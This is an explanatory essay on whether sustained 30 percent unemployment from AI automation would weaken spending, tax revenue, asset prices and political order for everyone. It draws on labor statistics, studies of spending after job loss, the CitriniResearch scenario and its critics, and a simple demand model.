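# Economic and Social Stability Under Very High Unemployment in an AI-Automated Economy

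## The argument in steps, and how unemployment is measured

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines take over work faster than the economy creates new jobs. The economist David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1821, and John Maynard Keynes popularized the term in 1930. In the two centuries since Ricardo wrote, new kinds of work eventually absorbed most of the people machines displaced. Artificial intelligence has reopened the question of whether this will continue, because it can do office and professional work, possibly including much of the new work that displaced people would otherwise take up.

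Most discussion concerns the people who would lose their jobs, but very high unemployment could also harm everyone else. If about 30 percent of the workforce had no work for years, consumer spending, tax revenue, asset prices and political order might all weaken, and each might weaken the others. People who kept their jobs, or who live on profits, rents and interest, would then lose as well. Few forecasters predict 30 percent unemployment, and the figure is assumed here only to examine what would follow.

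Unemployment on that scale could occur in a depression or under automation, but the two differ in how much the economy produces. In a depression, output collapses, and factories and offices stand idle because too few people buy what they could make. Under automation, the economy could produce more than before while fewer people earn wages. It would have enough goods to support everyone, and the problem would be how people get the income to buy them. Evidence from past depressions therefore only partly applies to an automated economy.

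### The argument

The argument has six premises.

1. AI removes jobs faster than new ones appear, and unemployment stays near 30 percent.
2. Spending falls, because households that lose their wages buy less.
3. Tax revenue falls as the need for public support rises.
4. Asset prices fall, including those of shares and houses.
5. Political order weakens.
6. Each of these effects feeds the others, so nobody is insulated.

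Versions of this idea predate today's AI systems. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) and again in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that workers are also the customers for what machines produce, so automation on a large enough scale would reduce demand for its own output. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that digital networks concentrate income among the owners of the most powerful computers, while a market economy depends on a broad middle class with money to spend.

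The claim that nobody is insulated is the hardest of the six to establish. Capital owners benefit when machines replace workers because their wage costs fall. They end up worse off only if their losses from lower sales, higher taxes, falling asset prices and disorder exceed that benefit. A reader can accept that mass unemployment would cut spending and still doubt that shareholders as a group would be poorer.

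### Basic terms

Displacement is the loss of jobs or wages because machines take over the work. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks that employ people, which offsets displacement. Unemployment could stay near 30 percent only if reinstatement lagged behind displacement for years. The labor share is the part of national income that is paid for work, and the rest is the capital share. Displacement can lower the labor share even while national income grows.

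Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreign buyers. Potential output is what the economy could produce if everyone who wanted work had it. A household's marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is the share of any extra income that it spends, so a household that spends 60 cents of an extra dollar has an MPC of 0.6. Because one person's spending is another's income, a cut in spending by some people leads others to cut theirs. The multiplier is the total change in output for each dollar of the initial change in spending. With a multiplier of 1.5, a cut of $100 billion lowers output by $150 billion. A firm that lays off workers also reduces sales at the other firms where those workers shopped. Economists call this a demand externality because the firm making the layoffs does not bear that cost.

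Governments can respond with transfers, which are payments from the state to households, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income. Automatic stabilizers are taxes that fall and benefits that rise in a downturn without any new law. Central banks can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing. The natural rate of interest is the real rate (the rate after inflation) at which demand equals potential output. If it falls far enough, the central bank reaches the zero lower bound, the limit near zero below which it cannot usefully cut rates.

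A threshold is a level beyond which a system behaves differently in kind rather than just getting worse. Calling 30 percent unemployment a threshold implies, for example, that a government able to cope with 25 percent would fail at 30. Harm that grew steadily from 5 percent upward would also be serious, but it would not involve a threshold.

### What the unemployment rate counts

The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one. In the United States, the figure comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, not from a count of people drawing benefits. Under the rules in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, anyone who did any work for pay or profit during the survey week counts as employed. To count as unemployed, a person must have no job, be available for work, and have actively looked for work in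 the previous four weeks. Sending an application counts as actively looking, but reading job advertisements does not. People awaiting recall from a layoff do not need to have looked. The labor force is the sum of the employed and the unemployed. It excludes everyone else, including retired people, most full-time students, and people who have given up looking.

These rules give a consistent series, but they put some people who have lost work into other categories. The bureau therefore publishes broader and narrower measures as well, which it labels U-1 to U-6. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2025) gave these figures for November 2025:

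| Measure | People it covers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| U-1 | Unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | 1.8% |
| U-2 | Job losers and people whose temporary jobs ended | 2.1% |
| U-3 | All unemployed people (the official rate) | 4.6% |
| U-4 | U-3 plus discouraged workers | 4.9% |
| U-5 | U-4 plus all other marginally attached people | 5.6% |
| U-6 | U-5 plus people working part time for economic reasons | 8.7% |

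Marginally attached people want a job, are available for work, and have looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. Discouraged workers are marginally attached people who stopped looking for a job-market reason, such as believing that no job exists for them. People working part time for economic reasons want full-time work but have had to accept part-time hours.

The employment rate, which the bureau calls the employment-population ratio, is the share of the adult civilian population outside institutions that has a job. It does not depend on whether people without jobs are looking for work. However, it also falls when people retire or stay longer in education, so a decline does not necessarily mean there is a shortage of work.

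Displacement can show up in any of these figures or in none. A displaced worker of 60 may retire early and leave the labor force. Another may go from 40 hours of work a week to 15 and count as employed. A third may take a full-time job at half the old salary, which affects neither the official rate nor U-6. Employers may also leave vacancies unfilled, so nobody is laid off and the loss falls on people who would have entered the occupation.

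US data on displaced workers include several of these outcomes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers 3.3 million people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 because their employer closed or moved, had too little work, or abolished their position. All had held the job for at least three years. This category is broader than displacement by machines. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again, 18.3 percent were unemployed, and 15.7 percent were outside the labor force. The official unemployment count therefore excluded nearly half of those without a job. Among people who had moved from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the survey two years earlier.

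A hypothetical town of 1,000 adults shows how far the official unemployment rate can differ from the amount of work lost. At first, 600 adults have full-time jobs, 25 are unemployed and 375 are outside the labor force. AI then takes over the jobs of 180 people, 30 percent of those employed. Of these, 60 find part-time work at half their old hours, 60 keep looking and 60 stop looking. Reemployment is much rarer than in the bureau's survey, on the assumption that AI has made jobs scarce, but the even split between searching and giving up is close to what the survey recorded. A year later, 30 more people have stopped looking.

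| | Before | After the job losses | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 600 | 480 | 480 |
| Unemployed | 25 | 85 | 55 |
| Outside the labor force | 375 | 435 | 465 |
| Official unemployment rate | 4.0% | 15.0% | 10.3% |
| U-6 | 4.0% | 32.8% | 25.7% |
| Employment rate | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| Hours of work, as full-time jobs | 600 | 450 | 450 |

In this scenario, a quarter of all working hours have disappeared, but the official unemployment rate peaks at 15 percent and then falls to about 10 percent as people stop looking for work, although nobody has found a job. Even U-6 falls, because the people who gave up first have not looked for work in a year and no longer count as marginally attached. The employment rate and total hours do not recover.

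By the same arithmetic, an official unemployment rate of 30 percent is more extreme than it may sound. If half of the town's displaced workers left the labor force and none found new jobs, the official rate would reach 30 percent only after 250 of the 600 jobs, or more than 40 percent, had disappeared. "Thirty percent displaced" and "30 percent unemployed" are therefore different assumptions. The six-premise argument uses the second, although much of its force, especially on spending and taxes, depends on lost income, which could be very large at a lower official rate.

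### The Citrini scenario

In the best-known recent version of the argument, CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (February 22, 2026), the unemployment rate is only 10.2 percent. CitriniResearch, an investment research firm, developed the essay with Alap Shah of the firm LOTUS. The essay is written as a memo from June 2028 looking back on a crisis, and its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction."

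In the story, AI coding tools improve sharply in late 2025, and companies begin to lay off office workers in early 2026. At first, margins widen, share prices rise, and companies spend the savings on more AI. Then the layoffs begin to hurt other companies. When a client cuts 15 percent of its staff, a software firm that charges per user loses 15 percent of that client's licenses, and responds by cutting its own staff and buying AI. By early 2027, AI agents that shop on behalf of consumers are also taking income from businesses that had relied on customers' inertia, such as delivery apps, insurers and travel sites.

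Displaced professionals take worse jobs. One product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Because many others make similar moves, pay falls for workers already in those jobs. Professionals who still have jobs save more in case they are next. A recession has begun by the second quarter of 2027. National accounts include what the essay calls "Ghost GDP", output whose proceeds do not circulate through households. Losses spread through private credit and threaten mortgages, and share prices crash in November 2027. By mid-2028, federal receipts are 12 percent below projections, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is down 38 percent from its October 2026 peak. By then, protesters have blockaded the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks.

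Every link of the six-premise argument is present in the story, at a third of the supposed unemployment rate. This is because the people who lose work are high earners, who do a disproportionate share of consumer spending and hold large mortgages. Many of them also find other jobs, so the official rate excludes them even though they have lost most of their income.

The essay quickly found an audience on Wall Street, and the social media post that launched it drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. The article questions several of the essay's assumptions, including that companies could cut staff so quickly and that Washington would fail to act aggressively as unemployment rose. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, thought AI would most likely not be fundamentally different from earlier economic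 shocks. These objections are mainly about speed and policy. They leave open whether the chain would operate if layoffs did come that fast and governments did little.

### Jobs and forecasts in late 2026

Official figures show no sign of mass unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the US rate at 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. The counts in the same release imply a U-6 rate of about 7.5 percent. These figures do little to test the Citrini scenario, in which the official rate also stays fairly steady through 2026 and new benefit claims surge only in the third quarter of 2027.

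The unemployment rate fell even though fewer people were employed. Over the year, the number of unemployed people dropped by about 913,000, the number of employed people dropped by 123,000, and the employment rate slipped from 59.6 to 59.3 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, noted that the labor force had shrunk by 1 million in a year, and that hourly wages had risen by 3 percent while inflation was 3.7 percent. The labor economist Guy Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, argued instead that the labor force is probably not shrinking yet, citing a steady employment rate of 80.7 percent among people of prime working age. The bureau updates its population estimates every January, so comparisons across that month can mix real change with revision. These totals do not show that AI caused the changes.

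Studies that look directly for AI's effect on employment have found little effect overall, but some among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, while employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. They concluded that there was no widespread displacement.

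Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Most of this gap came from reduced hiring, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The three economists do not present the gap as a causal estimate. It shrinks when they control for education, some of it predates generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

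An unemployment rate can miss displacement that takes the form of slower hiring, and *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggested that AI's effects may be appearing in that form across the economy. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) checked for hidden joblessness in this vulnerable group by also counting as unemployed those graduates who wanted a job but were not looking. This raised the group's unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader rate showed no statistically significant increase in summer 2026 either.

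In 2025, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale examined the share of workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, which should fall if AI is automating jobs at scale. They reported for Brookings that this share had remained steady over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI use and employment.

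Such results are more reassuring if the studies could have detected small effects. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares them with an extreme case in which employers cut an hour of employment for every hour that AI saves. Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for each hour they spend using AI, so in that case employment would fall by roughly 0.36 percent for each 1 percent of work time that involves AI. When Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison, the data were compatible with a fall of up to 0.39 percent, so the extreme case remains possible.

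It would still be small in absolute terms. In surveys from late 2024 to mid-2026 that Meng and Chen cite, American workers used generative AI for only 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working time and reported time savings of 1.4 to 2.2 percent. If all of those savings became job losses, about 2 percent of work would disappear. However, the calculation relies on workers' reports of their own use and may leave out tasks that AI systems do with no worker involved. A small effect at low levels of use also doesn't limit how large the effect could be at high levels.

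An open letter published on July 13, 2026 addressed that gap between present evidence and possible futures. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced that more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized the letter, and Fortune (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reproduces most of its four sentences. The signatories hold that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and much faster. They list "large-scale job displacement" among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities, and call for research and new institutions.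 They give no estimate of unemployment, so the letter is good evidence that leading economists take large-scale displacement seriously, but not that they expect a particular amount of it.

Forecasts of job loss vary widely. A month before the letter, the Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists. Half expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to a summary by the newsletter Platformer, reproduced in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). By contrast, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. A rate of 30 percent is well above that range. In the US labor force of November 2026, it would mean about 51 million unemployed people, compared with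 the actual 6.9 million.

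## How much spending disappears when wages stop

The argument's second premise is that households buy less when they lose their wages. This is true, but at first they usually cut spending by much less than the lost wage, because benefits, savings and a partner's pay cover part of the loss. Total spending therefore depends heavily on how long those supports last.

### From the last paycheck to the last benefit payment

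Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, used bank records to follow 182,361 US households month by month. The households banked with JPMorgan Chase and received unemployment benefits between January 2014 and June 2016. Ganong and Noel compared these households' spending on nondurables, such as groceries, fuel and restaurant meals, with what households in the same data spent while employed.

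When the job ends, the average household's monthly income falls by about $470, even after benefits begin, and the household cuts nondurable spending by $158, or 6 percent. While benefits continue, spending falls by less than 1 percent a month. In most of the states studied, benefits stop after six months, and spending then drops by 12 percent in one month, more than in all the earlier months combined. Grocery spending falls by 16 percent and drugstore purchases by 15 percent. By this point the household spends roughly a fifth less than it did before the layoff. It has used only about $1,400 of its assets and borrowed very little on credit cards.

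Florida helps test whether the end of benefits causes the second drop. Benefits there lasted only four months, and spending fell at four months instead of six. Households knew the date in advance and could have saved for it, but many did not. Ganong and Noel conclude that a substantial minority of households spend roughly what they receive each month. *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) estimated that during the pandemic, unemployed people spent 27 to 42 cents of each extra benefit dollar within a month, even when they had more cash than usual.

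The pattern in Britain is similar, although benefits there don't depend on previous pay. In *Unemployment, benefits and household spending* (2026), the Institute for Fiscal Studies followed 10,760 people who lost jobs between 2018 and 2023 and claimed benefits. They lost about £1,800 a month in earnings, gained £600 in benefits and cut spending by £550, or just over 20 percent. In the least-protected third of the sample, income fell by about 90 percent and spending by 26 percent. In the best-protected third, income fell by about 30 percent and spending by 6 percent. These groups also differed in earnings and family size, so benefits may not explain the whole gap.

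Andersen, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?*, used Danish records to follow 10,002 people for two years after they lost a job, whether or not they found another. Government transfers replaced two-thirds of the lost wages. Households made up for 30 percent of the remaining loss by cutting spending and about half by saving less or drawing on savings. Gifts from family and other income covered about 10 percent, and a partner's extra earnings covered less.

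These studies probably understate how much spending would fall if 30 percent of the labor force were unemployed for years. A partner can work more hours only if an employer wants the extra hours, and relatives can help only if they still have incomes. Savings would also run out, since Ganong and Noel estimate that the median household has only about $4,100 in cash and assets it can quickly turn into cash.

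### Lower pay in the next job

A new job does not necessarily restore the old income. In the Danish data, the average wage loss after two years was still almost half its initial size. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up men's losses over the 20 years after a mass layoff, discounting later years at 5 percent. Men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings, compared with 2.8 years for those who lost them when it was above 8 percent. For someone who had earned $60,000 a year, those losses would be $84,000 and $168,000. These data can't provide a figure for 30 percent unemployment, but they clearly point to larger losses.

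Much of the earnings loss comes from lower hourly pay. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found that the hourly wages of people in Washington State who lost jobs in the Great Recession fell at once and recovered slowly. A household can use savings to get through a few bad months, but if its pay is permanently lower, it eventually has to spend less.

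Workers displaced by technology appear to fare worse than other displaced workers. Economists at Goldman Sachs followed more than 20,000 Americans over four decades and identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* that, over ten years, the real earnings of people displaced from those occupations grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job. Their earnings also grew 5 points less than those of other displaced workers, partly because they moved into more routine work.

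How well graduates recover is less clear, which matters because AI threatens many graduate jobs. The Goldman economists found that young, college-educated and urban workers displaced by technology lost only about half as much as other workers it displaced. But a policy brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago reports larger losses for graduates. Ten years after displacement, people with a bachelor's degree earned 36 percent less than comparable people who had kept their jobs, while those without a degree earned 18 percent less.

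Losses also vary widely around the average. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) examined firm closures in West Germany between 2000 and 2005 and found that a minority of workers with catastrophic losses accounted for much of the average loss. If the same holds for AI, many displaced households would eventually spend about as much as before, while some would face a very deep and lasting cut. Such cuts would presumably be more common if jobs stayed scarce for years.

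### Cutting back before a layoff

People who still have jobs may also spend less if they expect layoffs. An extra $100 is worth more to a household that has lost its wage than to one on full pay, so it makes sense to save even though the layoff may never come. Economists call this precautionary saving, and the professionals who keep their jobs in CitriniResearch's scenario do the same.

Fear of job loss is strongest among people with the most to spend. Fortune (2026) reported in January that worries about job stability in the University of Michigan's consumer survey were especially high among people with higher incomes and more education. In a New York Fed survey in August 2025, the highest earners were the most likely to fear being out of work within a year. Axios' *It's a feel-bad job market for high-earning professionals* (2026) linked this pessimism to white-collar layoffs such as Amazon's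 cut of 16,000 corporate jobs.

So far, though, high earners as a group have not cut back. Fortune (2026) reported estimates by the research firm Moody's Analytics that spending by the top fifth of households grew by 4 percent after inflation in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while spending by everyone else was flat. There is slightly stronger evidence from an earlier recession that fear of job loss reduces spending. Researchers at JPMorgan Chase found that people were already spending less before they were laid off, but their incomes were falling too, so fear may not have been the reason.

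None of these sources gives the size of the effect, but a simple calculation shows what it could be. If wages are 60 percent of national income and 26 percent of them disappear, the people still working earn about 44 percent of the original national income. Each extra percentage point of pay they save then reduces spending by about 0.44 percent of that original income, so saving an extra 5 points would reduce it by about 2.2 percent of that income. Ganong and Noel found that many households do not prepare even for a loss of income they know is coming, which suggests that the response would be uneven. Households with little spare cash may be unable to save more, whereas high earners have plenty of spending they could postpone.

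### Who does the spending

High earners account for a large share of US consumption, but estimates of that share differ by a factor of two. Advisor Perspectives (2026), republishing a Bloomberg column, and Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, compare the main sources:

| Estimate | Top 10% of households by income | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | 45.8% (2025) | 57.2% (average for the 2020s) |
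| Dallas Fed, adapting the Moody's method | not given | 56.5% (average for the 2020s) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics survey | 22.9% (2024) | 38.3% |
| Government prototype combining survey and national accounts | 25.7% (2023) | not given |

Moody's uses data on wealth and financial flows to estimate how much each income group saves, and counts the rest of the group's disposable income as spending. Any error in estimated saving becomes an error in estimated spending. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households directly what they spend, but people forget some purchases, and those with the highest incomes are the most reluctant to answer. Its survey now captures less than 60 percent of the consumer spending in the national accounts.

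The truth probably lies between the two, and there is a good argument that Moody's figure is too high. The economist Antoine Levy points out that most estimates put the top tenth's share of disposable income at between 30 and 37 percent. Since high earners save more of their income than other people, their share of spending should be lower still. However, some very wealthy people spend by borrowing against their assets, which income data don't capture. CitriniResearch's figures, more than 50 percent for the top tenth and about 65 percent for the top fifth, are higher than any in the table.

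Layoffs among lawyers, managers and programmers would reduce spending by more than the same number of layoffs among average earners, provided that both groups cut back by the same percentage. On the lowest estimate, the top tenth of households does 22.9 percent of the spending, so households in that group spend about 2.3 times the overall average. On Moody's figure, the ratio is 4.6.

That condition may not hold at first. In the Danish study, households with more liquid assets made smaller cuts, and in CitriniResearch's scenario, displaced professionals keep up appearances for two or three quarters before they cut back. Some of the top tenth's spending also comes from investments and business profits, which a layoff doesn't affect. But benefits usually replace less of a high salary. Denmark pays 90 percent of the old wage, up to about $3,000 a month.

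CitriniResearch goes further and describes a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment that reduces discretionary consumer spending by 3 to 4 percent. The essay also attributes about 75 percent of that spending to white-collar workers. If 2 percent of them stopped all discretionary spending, and they had been average spenders, the total would fall by about 1.5 percent, which is at most half the drop the essay describes. To reach 3 or 4 percent, the people laid off would have to have spent at least twice as much as the average white-collar worker, or workers who kept their jobs would have to cut back too.

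### The first round of lost spending

For a rough estimate of the effect on the whole economy, suppose unemployment rises from 4 to 30 percent and the people who lose their jobs earned average pay. Suppose also that wages are 60 percent of national income, benefits replace 40 percent of lost pay, and the marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is 0.9.

- Lost wages are 0.26 × 0.60, or 15.6 percent of national income.
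- After benefits, households are short of 0.6 × 15.6, or about 9.4 percent.
- They cut spending by 0.9 × 9.4, or about 8.4 percent.

Without benefits, the cut would be 0.9 × 15.6, or about 14 percent.

Later rounds of spending cuts add to this. If each round is a third as large as the one before, the multiplier is 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ..., or 1.5. Output would then fall by about 13 percent with benefits and 21 percent without. Each round can be much smaller than an MPC of 0.9 implies, because taxes, imports and profits absorb part of every lost dollar before it reaches another worker's pay. The multiplier of 1.5 is an assumption, and the true figure would depend on what the government and the central bank did.

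Measured figures can replace some of the other assumptions. US unemployment benefits typically replace about 45 percent of previous pay, but Ganong and Noel cite data showing that only 27 percent of unemployed households received them in 2015. At those rates, benefits would replace only about 12 percent of all lost wages. Recently laid-off workers are more likely to qualify than other unemployed people, so the true share would probably start higher and then fall as benefits ran out.

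The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is harder to estimate. Ganong and Noel put it at 0.27, but that covers only nondurable spending over one month. Counting all the money leaving bank accounts raised their figure to 0.83, an upper bound because it includes transfers to savings accounts. The Danish households cut spending by 30% of their net loss over two years.

| Share of lost pay that benefits replace | MPC | First-round fall in spending, % of national income | Total fall with a multiplier of 1.5 |
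|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.9 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| None | 0.9 | 14.0 | 21.1 |
| 12% | 0.27 (US, nondurables, one month) | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 12% | 0.30 (Denmark, two years) | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| 12% | 0.83 (US upper bound) | 11.4 | 17.1 |
| 12% | 0.9 | 12.3 | 18.5 |

The estimate of lost spending varies by a factor of three depending on the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), and the right value depends mostly on how long households have gone without wages. An MPC near 0.3 suits the first months, when households have savings and expect to find work. After several years, most households would have nothing left to draw on, and 0.8 or 0.9 becomes more realistic. The higher figures are therefore the better guide for this scenario, in which 30 percent unemployment lasts for years.

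The size of the fall also depends on how much the people who lose their jobs had earned. If they had earned 50 percent more than average, lost wages would equal 23.4 percent of national income, and the first-round fall in the original example would be 12.6 percent instead of 8.4 percent. Extra saving by people who still had jobs would make the fall larger.

These figures leave out what employers do with the wages they no longer pay, which in the example equal 15.6 percent of national income. If firms or their owners spent most of that money, total spending would fall by much less.

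## Whether an economy can produce more and still sell less

The wages that firms stop paying become profit for owners, lower prices for customers, or payment for the machines that replaced the workers. Several economists who replied to CitriniResearch's scenario thought the essay included the workers' lost income but left out where that money went.

### The accounting objection to "Ghost GDP"

CitriniResearch uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output whose proceeds do not circulate through households. In its example, a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota does the work that 10,000 office workers in Manhattan used to do. The output still counts toward gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, so GDP keeps growing. But the chips buy nothing, so the businesses that served the office workers lose customers.

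Statisticians can measure GDP by adding up what an economy produces or what people spend on it, and by definition the two totals are equal:

Output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

Net exports are exports minus imports. If measured output rises, at least one item on the right side of the equation must rise too. Unsold goods also fit the equation, because the national accounts treat them as investment in inventories. But firms do not accumulate unsold goods for long, and services such as customer support cannot be stored. "Ghost GDP" therefore cannot be output that keeps growing while nobody buys it.

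The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) based much of its reply on this identity, which rules out the possibility that "productivity surges but aggregate demand collapses while measured output rises." It argues that automation lowers costs, so either prices fall or profit margins widen. Lower prices leave consumers with more money for other things, and wider margins give firms more to invest. Owners of capital still spend some of any extra income, though a smaller share than workers do. A lasting contraction would require labor income to fall with no offsetting rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand. Citadel Securities also expects computing costs to slow automation, because rapid adoption raises the price of computing power and firms stop replacing workers in tasks where machines cost more.

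Economist Tyler Cowen answers "No" in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). He relies on Say's law, the idea that production generates the income needed to buy what it produces. He also argues that highly capable AI would bring new goods that people would want enough to buy even if they expected prices to fall. Falling prices would make the money people already hold worth more, which economists call the Pigou effect. And AI companies could not earn billions unless most people could afford much of what AI makes, since the revenue has to come from somebody. Cowen does not promise that everyone would be happy with the resulting distribution of income.

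Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, objected that CitriniResearch uses no explicit model, so readers cannot see which assumptions lead to the crash it describes. He could think of two "vaguely plausible" ways for an AI boom to crash the economy, one of them a financial crisis that starts with failing companies, but thought neither very likely. In an interview with Empiricrafting, *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, he was "pretty uncertain" about employment but still expected societies to find ways to redistribute income as long as people controlled what AI produced.

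Other critics focus on prices. Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, argues that CitriniResearch never considers what happens to the price of the services that displaced workers used to provide. Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, accepts that investors and workers who lose out to AI will spend less, but argues that lower prices would raise the real incomes of other Americans, who would spend more. He could find no example of technology causing a crisis of this kind by disrupting industries, and notes that the 1990s technology boom led to a recession only when it ended.

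In one of CitriniResearch's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Of the $30 million that employees lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the rest goes to the company's owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought* argues that the suppliers' share would soon shrink. A firm might replace $100 of labor with $70 of AI for a month or two, but after that the same AI would cost $7 and then 70 cents. Customers would gain most of the savings if competition forced firms to pass them on.

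The identity rules out the literal version of "Ghost GDP", but a weaker version is possible. GDP could hold steady or grow while households bought less, if firms invested enough. Consumption makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, so a 5 percent fall in consumption would remove spending equal to 3.5 percent of GDP. Citadel Securities put AI investment at about 2 percent of GDP in early 2026, so it would have to nearly triple to offset that loss.

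The identity between output and spending also holds at every level of output, so it does not show that output is high enough to give everyone a job. In 1933, at the bottom of the Great Depression, American output and spending were equal, and both were very low.

### Higher potential output, lower actual output

In a consistent version of the argument, AI raises potential output, but total spending falls. Firms cut production to match what they can sell, which leaves machines and people idle but prevents unsold goods from piling up.

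Some of CitriniResearch's critics accept that this could happen. Neil Shearing, chief economist at the research firm Capital Economics, thinks CitriniResearch's essay overstates the likely damage, but his *On that AI "doom loop"* (2026) calls one route to a slump "plausible". A few technology firms could earn very large profits from AI and save them, which would reduce demand and income across the economy. He expects governments to be able to prevent this by taxing the profits and spending the proceeds.

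In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas illustrates the idea with a story that Tom Cunningham suggested. An island has 100 workers, who spend everything they earn, and 10 owners, who each want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When self-operating nets replace the fishers, they move to the coconut groves, and the workers may be better off because fish are now cheap. Then someone invents a machine that harvests coconuts, and the workers, with no other jobs to move to, earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200, so the island produces 200.

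The story depends on two extreme assumptions: that workers lose all their income, and that owners don't want to buy anything more. Imas built a model to find out how far each assumption can be relaxed before output stops falling.

### Imas's model

Output in this model depends entirely on spending. Households have some baseline consumption that does not depend on their current income, and they also spend part of each dollar they earn. Investment is zero at first. Output then equals

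baseline consumption / (1 − average MPC)

Imas assumes a marginal propensity to consume (MPC) of 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. The average MPC depends on each group's share of national income. With a labor share of 0.60, it is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2, or 0.62. If baseline consumption is 38, output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100.

Now suppose AI reduces the labor share to 0.05 and prices fall by 30 percent. The average MPC drops to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.235. Lower prices raise baseline consumption, but only to about 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls by almost half, to 40/0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before. Each dollar of baseline consumption now supports $1.31 of output, down from $2.63.

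A smaller decline in the labor share can also reduce output, depending on how much baseline consumption grows. Let *g* be the new level of baseline consumption divided by the old one, and *s* the new labor share. The new average MPC is 0.2 + 0.7*s*, so output falls if

38*g* / (0.8 − 0.7*s*) < 100

which is the same as

*s* < (0.8 − 0.38*g*) / 0.7

| Growth of baseline consumption | Output falls if the labor share drops below |
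|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |
| 111% or more | Output does not fall at any labor share |

Any decline in the labor share reduces output if baseline consumption does not grow. But if baseline consumption slightly more than doubles, output rises even when workers earn nothing.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for 30 percent unemployment. In the earlier example, a rise in unemployment from 4 to 30 percent removed wages equal to 15.6 percent of national income. If owners receive that money instead, the labor share falls from 60 to about 44 percent. Baseline consumption would then have to grow by 29 percent to keep output at 100. If it grew by only 5 percent, as in Imas's example, output would fall by about 18 percent.

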